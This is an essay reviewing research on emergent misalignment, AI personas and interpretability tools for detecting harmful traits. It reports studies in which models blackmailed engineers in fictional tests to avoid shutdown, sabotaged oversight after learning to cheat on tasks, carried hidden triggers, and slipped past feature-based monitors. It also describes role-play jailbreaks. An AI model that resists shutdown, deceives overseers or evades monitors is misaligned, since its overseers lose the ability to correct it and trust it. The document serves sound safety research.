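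Reddy and colleagues found no clear connection at this stage. They measured how often a random example of insecure code had a gradient closer to that of harmful answers than a random example of secure code did. Chance would give 50%. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the figure was 55% for one model and 43% for another. After fine-tuning, it was 60% for the first and 87% for the second. Both studies could be right, because a difference as small as Nadaf's might show up only when the code is identical. Still, results from the first step of training are weak evidence that the model already linked insecure code to harmful authors.

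Results for the prediction about multiple subjects were also mixed. Spreading the same total amount of bad data over four subjects raised the probability of harmful answers more than Nadaf's comparisons could explain. But a measure that also counted changes in harmless answers reversed one of those comparisons, and the judge's results showed no reliable increase over training on a single subject.

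All of Nadaf's experiments used one model that had already been through post-training, so they cannot show whether the subspace came from pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from public checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3-7B. They extracted a direction for an "evil" persona after 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. Similar directions may therefore exist in other base models, but nobody has shown that Nadaf's subspace existed before post-training.

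### Evidence against a single evil persona

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning makes models more harmful on some subjects than others, whereas they might be about equally harmful on every subject if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona. They measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. Prompts further away tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, though it varied widely between models.

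The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Another test used a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing a misalignment direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code raised that rate to 15.3%, while removing the direction extracted from the medical model itself lowered it to 1.3%.

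These results are evidence against a single persona that works the same way after any harmful training, but they are compatible with reuse because the distances come from the model's existing representations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that activations taken before harmful fine-tuning, from both the pretrained model and the assistant, could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning might strengthen several existing features, in a mixture that depends on the subject and format of the data.

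Emergent misalignment is also less robust than the early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes it as brittle and highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the change on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The highest average was 0.57, for Ministral-3-14B. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.08 and 0.001. Qwen's score may be so low because its unusual design let the low-rank adapters change less of its computation.

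### Inoculation prompting

If the broader harm depends on what the training data implies about the speaker, changing that implication should reduce the harm. Inoculation prompting does this by adding to the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaving that instruction out when people use the model. An obedient assistant would write insecure code when told to, so the code is no longer much evidence of malice. The educational requests in Betley and colleagues' experiment had the same effect.

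*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code rarely gave misaligned answers if the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". But telling the models "You are evil" after training easily brought the harmful behaviour back. Instructions that mentioned writing code, even secure code, also brought it back to some extent. The models had therefore learned the behaviour but showed it mainly in certain contexts.

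Inoculation might also work by lowering the training loss. If an instruction already makes the model misbehave, the training examples are less surprising to it, so there is less for training to change. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Nevan Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly also tend to work better as inoculation. This finding is consistent with both explanations.

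Nadaf's measurement of the first training step helps separate these explanations. An inoculating instruction reduced the shift towards harmful answers, while a scrambled version of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. The instruction changed the direction of the training step, not just its size, which favours the explanation based on the implied speaker. But Nadaf did not continue training to see whether the final model was less harmful.

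### A goal, a style or a bundle of traits

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether harmful models also describe themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and asked each resulting model to choose which of two descriptions resembled it more closely, one of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned one. They also asked each model 350 other questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer.

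| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, sports or medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Another test paired one of a model's own answers with an alternative, and the model had to pick the one it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code picked its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time, but it picked its harmless ones 97% of the time.

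The simplest reading is that harmful behaviour and self-description are separate traits, and that some datasets change behaviour much more than self-description. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for the two traits were nearly at right angles. However, a deceitful character would also claim to be aligned and disown its harmful answers, so self-reports cannot rule out a coherent persona. The persona selection model, in which post-training selects among characters learned in pretraining, does not predict how coherent the selected character will be.

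The models' behavior is better evidence for a bundle. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to make harmful recommendations. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors.

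Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same overall rate of misalignment on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

The sarcasm features and the effect of data format suggest that style is part of the bundle. But style alone would not explain why Nadaf's directions produced so many misaligned answers, because those directions lay mostly outside the subspace for style.

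There is less evidence of a learned goal. The models in Weckauff and colleagues' study were inconsistent, giving harmful answers to many more questions when asked ten times than when asked once. Most of these experiments also score single answers, and a model can recommend a crime without pursuing any outcome. Wang and colleagues' preliminary work on models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks comes closer to showing a goal. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Even these behaviors could be separate habits. To show that such a model has a goal, researchers would need to block its usual way of causing some harmful outcome and see whether it finds another.

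## The AI assistant as a character built from human concepts

Harmful fine-tuning seems to work partly by strengthening traits that a model could already simulate. Three researchers at the AI company Anthropic think ordinary assistants come about in much the same way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe two steps:

1. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Predicting text well requires this, because what people write depends on what they believe and want.
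2. Post-training selects one character, which they call the Assistant, and refines it.

When someone chats with an AI assistant, the language model writes the Assistant's lines, much as a novelist writes dialogue. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, but are wary of attributing them to the language model. If they are right, post-training creates few goals from scratch, and most of an assistant's goals are ones a human or fictional character could have had.

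### The comparison with forelimbs

Pretraining produces a model that can simulate people pursuing many kinds of goals in many situations. To make an assistant, further training only has to determine the character's goals and traits. Simulating a character also suits the data used in this stage, because nearly all of it consists of conversations, and developers mostly reward behaviour that a helpful and knowledgeable person could show. Marks and colleagues therefore expect gradient descent to adapt the existing mechanisms for simulating characters instead of building a separate one for pursuing goals.

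They compare this to vertebrate forelimbs, such as the human arm, the bat's wing and the whale's flipper, which share the basic bones of one ancestral limb.

But shared bones are evidence of descent with modification, not of a change of function. Dogs and horses also share these bones, and both use them for walking. We know the bat's forelimb changed function only because we have separate reasons to think its ancestors walked on theirs.

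The Assistant is an exaptation only if the machinery behind it has changed function, and that depends on how we describe the machinery's old role. If the role was predicting text, it has changed a great deal, since the same machinery now helps decide which code to run or which email to send. But if the role was simulating characters, it has not changed, and post-training has only modified the character.

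The comparison is also less reassuring about an assistant's goals than it may seem. A whale's flipper evolved from a leg but is useless for walking. Similarly, an assistant's goals could develop from those of human characters and, after enough further training, no longer resemble any human's.

### The Assistant axis

Some of the best evidence for an inherited character comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied three open models in four steps:

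1. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role.
2. They averaged the model's activations over its answers in each role.
3. They did the same for its answers as the ordinary Assistant.
4. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the Assistant. The result is a direction that they call the Assistant axis.

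This direction was similar to the one along which the roles differed most. Reviewers and consultants were near the Assistant's end, while ghosts and bards were near the other. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to stop identifying themselves as AI systems. For example, one model told to act as an economist normally named its developer when asked where it came from. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo.

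Lu and colleagues then added the axis to the activations of two base models and had the models complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The team concluded that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

Because the axis came from finished assistants, this experiment shows only that the direction already had a related meaning in the base models, not that it was already the main difference between characters. One model, Gemma 2 27B, provides some evidence that it was. When the base version read answers written by the assistant version, its activations differed along nearly the same main directions. But because the assistant wrote those answers, some of the structure may come from the way assistants play roles.

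Post-training also seems to tie models only loosely to the Assistant character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis while helping with code, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the AI's own nature. In two models, the team counteracted this movement by preventing activations from falling below a typical value on the axis. When prompts used role-play to get around the models' safety training, this limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability.

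Another result suggests that the Assistant is a reference point for other characters. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), the further a character's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed that character's text as its own (a correlation of −0.88). Some of this may reflect writing style, since a character such as a pirate writes differently from an assistant.

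Some of an assistant's features do not come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which just under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features often relate to refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues also warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would exaggerate how much post-training reuses pretrained features.

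### Changing what a model reads about AI

The persona selection model is easy to fit to results after the fact. If training on insecure code had not made models broadly harmful, supporters of the persona selection model could have pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. Experiments that change the available characters and then measure the assistant's behavior are therefore more convincing.

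In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight language model. They removed most text about AI from the training data of one version. Two others got extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one version) or well (for the other) when the stakes were high. They then described situations to each base model and asked which of two actions an AI assistant would take. In one situation, the AI was designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

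| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the effect of the good examples extended to situations the documents had not covered.

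All four versions then went through the same post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with extra text about aligned AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version with ordinary text. Surprisingly, the version with extra text about misaligned AI also did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

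This is good evidence that descriptions of AI in pretraining can affect how an assistant answers questions about its conduct. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the models only chose between two written options. The models were also small, and the team trained each version only once. The post-training data contained little about deception or seeking power, so more relevant post-training might have reduced the difference. The good examples also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

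### What an assistant may inherit from human text

A part's history can limit what it does in a new role, or even in its old one. Biologists sometimes call this a legacy constraint, and the blind spot in vertebrate eyes is a standard example. The nerve fibres that carry signals from the retina lie in front of its light-sensitive cells, so they have to pass through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a spot with no light-sensitive cells. Octopus eyes have no blind spot because their nerve fibres lie behind the light-sensitive cells. The vertebrate arrangement results from the way the retina folds out of the embryo's brain. Evolution has never reversed it, probably because the intermediate stages would have worked badly. We rarely notice the blind spot because the other eye covers it and the brain fills it in.

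Human text may leave comparable marks on AI assistants. In the most harmless cases, the assistants describe themselves as if they were human. When Marks and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a blazer and a tie. Marks and colleagues think this happens because most of the characters the model draws on are human.

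Emotional reactions may have the same source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues doubt that training rewarded such reactions, since some of them seem to hurt performance. But difficult moments in the game could have caused both the panic and the bad reasoning, so the panic may not have made the reasoning worse. The expressions of panic also don't show that the model felt anything.

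Models also learn about fictional AI villains in pretraining, which is more worrying. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example of a goal that leads an AI to take over the world. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The experiment doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers had already written that the Assistant had one and the model only had to name it. It does show that a model may draw on familiar ideas about dangerous AI when it has to supply a plausible goal.

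The same influence appeared when Anthropic investigated why some Claude models blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on both documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

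The success of these stories does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because several kinds of training can correct the behaviour whatever its origin. Kutasov and colleagues also used a dataset in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas and no AI faced one. Three million tokens of it reduced misbehaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of situations closely resembling the tests.

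An assistant may also lack concepts it needs. Human characters rarely have to coordinate with many copies of themselves, and few would be comfortable with someone switching them off or rewriting their values. A model that uses the human concept of death to reason about shutdown might resist shutdown for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Marks and colleagues suggest adding training data that describes characters better suited to an AI's situation. They see Anthropic's principles for Claude partly as an attempt to create such a character.

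These constraints are probably easier to remove than the blind spot. Evolution could not redesign the retina all at once, whereas developers can correct an inherited assumption by training on new documents, though only if they notice it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding text about aligned AI only in a short extra stage after pretraining worked nearly as well as adding it throughout. After post-training, the two versions chose the misaligned action 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively.

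### Values without a character

In shard theory, goals also attach to existing concepts, but no character is needed to unify them. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who is rewarded by a friend's smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Eventually the person has what Pope and Turner call a friendship shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is nearby. The person gets the concept of a friend mostly from learning to predict the world, and reward then attaches a value to it.

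A language model might acquire goals in a similar way. For instance, pretraining would supply the concept of a passing software test, and reinforcement learning would then make the model favour whatever leads to passing tests. This could happen even if no character in the training text cared about passing tests as much as the model does.

The two theories differ most clearly about which traits should change together. If training selects a character, traits that usually go together in people should tend to appear together, even if training rewarded only one of them. Under shard theory, each influence can grow separately and be active in different situations. The mixed results on emergent misalignment do not clearly favour either theory. Both could be partly right, since a character could consist of many influences that pretraining had already linked.

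### Goals behind the character

A deeper disagreement is about whether anything besides the simulated character has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, of which these are the most important:

- On the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation. All goals belong to the characters in it, as a person's goals belong to the person and not to the laws of physics.
- On the masked shoggoth view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to achieve them. A shoggoth is a monster from horror fiction, and the Assistant is its friendly mask. In an unusual enough situation, it might take off the mask.
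- On the router view, the network always behaves like some character, but post-training has built a simple mechanism for choosing which one. That mechanism can work towards a goal that none of the characters has.

A router that selects which character a model simulates could deceive people even if every character is honest. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know, so someone who studied only the characters' motives would miss the deception.

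Marks and colleagues tested whether preferences extend beyond the Assistant by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message that appeared to come from a user. The user promised to flip a coin, then ask about the odds of rolling seven with two dice if it landed heads, or request a program to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

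They repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks, switching which side of the coin went with which task. The model consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the task it preferred as the Assistant, while its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed predictions about text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

The coin experiment rules out the idea that an assistant simply predicts text as its base model did, but it does not show where the preference comes from. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other text that the model writes. Or the model may have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a situation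 in which the network's supposed goals differ from the Assistant's, because in the coin experiment they were the same.

Other behaviour counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. Outside the chat format, assistants usually continue text much as base models do. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a code file and completed the file. We might expect an agent that always pursued its own goals to show more signs of them in such cases, though it could also have no reason to act.

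In its summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the theory explains an important part of how AI assistants behave, but less sure that the explanation is complete or will stay accurate.

### The effect of more reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters. Networks starting from random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so their goal-directed play cannot have come from a persona. But these networks had no characters to reuse, so they are not evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a network that has already learned thousands of characters.

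There are reasons to think that enough reinforcement learning could still produce non-human goals. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help with many different goals, so a model could come to favour them whatever character it started with. *how does reinforcement learning affect models* adds that a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read under heavy reinforcement learning, which would be odd if training only chose among human characters. However, the written reasoning may be a tool for calculation rather than part of how the Assistant expresses itself, in which case strange reasoning could serve ordinary goals.

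*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that relying on personas will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI) even if the persona selection model is roughly true today. No human text contains a real example of a superintelligent mind, so the network would have to extrapolate. People's values change as they learn and reflect, and a network that learns from huge numbers of programming problems would probably extend those values differently than people would. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* compares personas to training wheels and proposes learning to align models without personas.

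One reply is that people who became superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Another is that a model would keep the motivations that earlier training had strengthened, so it would not suddenly have to predict how a superintelligence behaves. The second reply is plausible if the changes are gradual, but gradual changes can still add up to a large one, as when the forelimb of a land mammal became the whale's flipper.

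Current models already choose goals differently from people in at least some settings. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared the two in an experiment where participants set their own goals. Telling the models to act like human participants made little difference, which suggests that changing a model's character does not easily change how it chooses goals. However, the models may have been bad at imitating people in an unfamiliar task.

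Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training will create more opportunities for goals that belong to no character. They think this is more likely if developers train models for work that no person does, such as controlling machinery in hundreds of factories at once. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they did not find that the persona selection model became a worse guide to how assistants behave. But they based this on impression rather than measurement, and developers have since released much more capable models.

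Pretraining text now also includes much writing by and about earlier AI assistants, so new models no longer have to build the Assistant character from those of therapists, consultants and fictional robots. Future assistants may inherit more from earlier assistants than from people, including habits those assistants first acquired in post-training.

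## Whether goals built from old concepts are easier to read or quicker to change

Pretraining text contains examples of an assistant's traits, whether those traits come from people or from earlier assistants. Researchers can use these examples to search a trained model for a worrying trait, which would be much harder for a goal the network had invented. But if a disposition already exists, a little training might be enough to switch it on.

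### Detectors built from human examples

Marks and colleagues expect the persona selection model to make an assistant's internals easier to audit. If they are right, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so auditors know roughly what to look for. The network may also represent these traits while it is answering, so a detector could pick them up.

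In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues built detectors of this kind, called persona vectors. To find the vector for a trait such as malice or sycophancy, they compared a model's activations when instructions encouraged the trait and when they discouraged it. Adding the vector made the model show the trait. When fine-tuning strengthened a trait, it also tended to move the model's activations along that trait's vector, so the team could track the change and predict which datasets would cause it. According to Marks and colleagues, the "evil" vector breaks down into narrower features, such as insults and psychological manipulation, that also respond to pretraining text.

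Even a simple detector can find a hidden behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that behaved normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in the prompt. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues took the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted one set from the other. Prompts with the trigger scored higher along the resulting direction than normal prompts more than 99% of the time. However, activations for the two kinds of prompt differed so much that many other directions would also have separated them.

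Detectors can also give early warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data and found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad. In behavioural tests, they found no misalignment until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Developers can use known features to clean a dataset before training. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model, Gemma-2 2B, in which researchers removed the half of a mixed code dataset that lay closest to toxic features. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less.

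But these tools detect concepts, which are not the same as goals. A deception feature may be active because the model is writing a novel about a liar. It may also have no effect on the behaviour in question, like the *engrailed* ring around the fly's spiracle. Even if steering shows that a feature affects the behaviour, researchers have to check that it pushes the model towards the same outcome in different situations before they call it part of a goal.

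### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Auditors do not always know which trait to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that they can sometimes work out what a model learned without a prior guess. The method has three steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, and average the difference in their activations at each of the first few tokens.
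2. Translate this difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name whatever the activations represent.
3. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the model was steered in this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks instead.

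The team tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent that saw the method's results and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The traces from that model pointed to cats, so the method had found a preference and not just the subject of the training data.

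Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. When they removed this constant difference, the models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the traces. Training a base model to be a general chat assistant left few traces or none. The method therefore works best on artificially narrow training, and they warn that models trained this way may be poor stand-ins for real assistants.

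Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with mixed data by comparing the models' outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score before converting the scores to probabilities. For each token v after a text x, they calculated

Δᵥ(x) = fine-tuned model's score − base model's score

They then identified the tokens that appeared most often among those with the largest score increases. Fine-tuning on cake recipes, for instance, may slightly raise the score of "cake" even where neither model would write it. This method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

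In models with deliberately planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases. It also picked up incidental formatting. One group of words was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents.

### Do the tools favour old features?

Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, and this applies to much of the evidence here. Wang and colleagues' dictionary of features, for example, came from pretraining text, so it might lack features that first arose in post-training. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that only about 5% of features changed much when a language model learned to process images, but it started from a dictionary made for the original model, so it might also have missed new features.

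One alternative is a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* why this can also favour old features. The dictionary can use only a few features at a time, and common features that both models share reduce its error most, so it may never learn a rare feature from narrow fine-tuning. They therefore reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that could differ between the models, and trained these to predict the difference in activations. In all ten fine-tuned models they tested, this version found features that could change the trained behaviour.

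Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and classify shared features as new. In one comparison in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), an older type of crosscoder classified 246 features as unique to the fine-tuned model, but 235 of them were probably shared. Biologists have similarly mistaken old genes for new ones. A newer type of crosscoder made no such errors in that comparison, but it may hide more new features than the older type, because it limits the number of active features in the way that Kassem and colleagues blame for hiding them.

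Barez and colleagues describe a more careful procedure, in which researchers start with the base model's dictionary and retrain it in stages, changing the text and the model separately before changing both. A feature that appears only when the fine-tuned model reads the fine-tuning data probably came from fine-tuning. The procedure guards against mistaking the effect of unfamiliar text for a new feature, but it does not show how many new features the dictionary missed.

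To estimate that number, researchers could plant features of both kinds by fine-tuning some models to rely on features the base model already has, and others to rely on something it could not have learned, such as an arbitrary code. The two kinds should affect the models' answers equally strongly. Suppose a tool finds 90% of the old features but only 30% of the new ones. If it detects 95 old features and 5 new ones in a real assistant, the corrected numbers are about 106 and 17, so new features make up 14% of the total rather than 5%. Researchers would also have to correct for features that the tool misclassifies. Planted features might also be easier to find than natural ones.

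### How suddenly misalignment appears

If a model already contains a harmful character, fine-tuning may only have to strengthen it, so the change could be abrupt. Edward Turner and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2025. They caused emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible low-rank adapter. They found that during training, the model shifted sharply from aligned to misaligned behaviour, and the direction the adapter was learning also turned suddenly.

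That result has not proved reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* describes a similar experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on risky financial advice. The adapter's direction changed suddenly at about step 200, but the rate of misaligned answers did not change with it. In later rounds of training, the direction fluctuated whether the model was becoming more harmful or less.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned in both of their training runs. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model stayed about as aligned as its comparison copy until step 8 of about 40, then alignment fell sharply. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly in alignment from the comparison copy came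 between steps 8 and 36. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so developers could often avoid misalignment by stopping training early.

The simplest version of the persona explanation does not easily account for this delay. If insecure code is strong evidence of a malicious author, the malicious character should strengthen while the model is learning to write such code, not mainly afterwards. But a checkpoint counted as safe whenever the difference was not statistically significant, so small early changes could have gone unnoticed. Wang and colleagues' mixtures show that a persona feature can become more active before behavioural tests detect any harm.

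Scoring answers against a cutoff can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model's average alignment score falls steadily from 80 to 20 over 60 steps, and individual answers are spread evenly within five points of the average. If answers below 30 count as misaligned, the misalignment rate rises from 0% to 100% in just ten steps, as the average falls from 35 to 25. But Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores, so a cutoff does not explain the drop in DeepSeek-V3.1.

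### Quick reversal and slow relapse

Emergent misalignment can also disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on good health advice instead, for the same number of steps, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

After further training, the model given health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the model given secure code. Unrelated good examples may therefore suppress the broader harm without fully undoing the original training that caused it.

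*An Emergent Mirage* gives another reason for caution. Training on 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and bad advice could make the model harmful again.

Misalignment can also return while developers are actively suppressing it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 features that controlled misalignment in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. For a feature whose activity z rises with misalignment, the penalty is proportional to

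max(0, z − z_original)²

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the features using bad financial advice, but the same 20 features also worked for six other subjects. The penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average, and the models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data almost as well as without it. When Nadaf removed a persona subspace, however, the trained skill was lost too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's result is therefore better evidence that developers can separate a narrow lesson from its broader effects.

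But misalignment gradually returned with further passes through the same data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model, the harmful behaviour disappeared, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer, probably in features they had not penalized. They then searched the layer again and found more features that could produce misalignment. Penalizing these as well kept the rate of misalignment lower.

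During this relapse, a monitor that tracked only the original 20 features might have reported little change, because the penalty was suppressing them. Developers who use the same features to train and check a model may inadvertently train it to pass the check.

### Changes without any training

A model's behaviour can also change sharply between two prompts while its weights stay the same. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary assistant answers. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When it was instructed to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code data, the rate was 22.3%.

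An everyday topic can also be the cue. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Retraining on good examples reduces this problem but may not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour. The model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times the rate without it. So tests that lack the right cue, like those Wang and colleagues used after 35 steps, could make a reversal look more complete than it is.

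### How much warning developers get

A goal can be both easy to read and quick to change. Even if the change takes only thirty-five training steps, a developer can pause after any of them and inspect the model. An abrupt change in behaviour may also follow a gradual change in features, and a detector could then warn the developer before behavioural tests do. But the detector has to cover the right features, and someone has to check it often enough.

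Changes caused by context are harder to anticipate. Even a feature that is easy to interpret may look normal in every test before release if it becomes active only after a cue, so developers would have to monitor the model during use. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature might help, since it responds strongly to prompts that get around safety training by asking a model to adopt a persona. It is unknown whether the feature would also respond to a harmless mention of fishing.

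Being able to change a model's goals quickly helps developers fix problems, but it can also help people with worse intentions. If a few hundred examples can correct a model, a similar number may be enough to make it harmful again. A company that keeps a model's weights private can refuse to fine-tune it on suspicious data, but once the company publishes the weights, it can no longer control how other people retrain the model.
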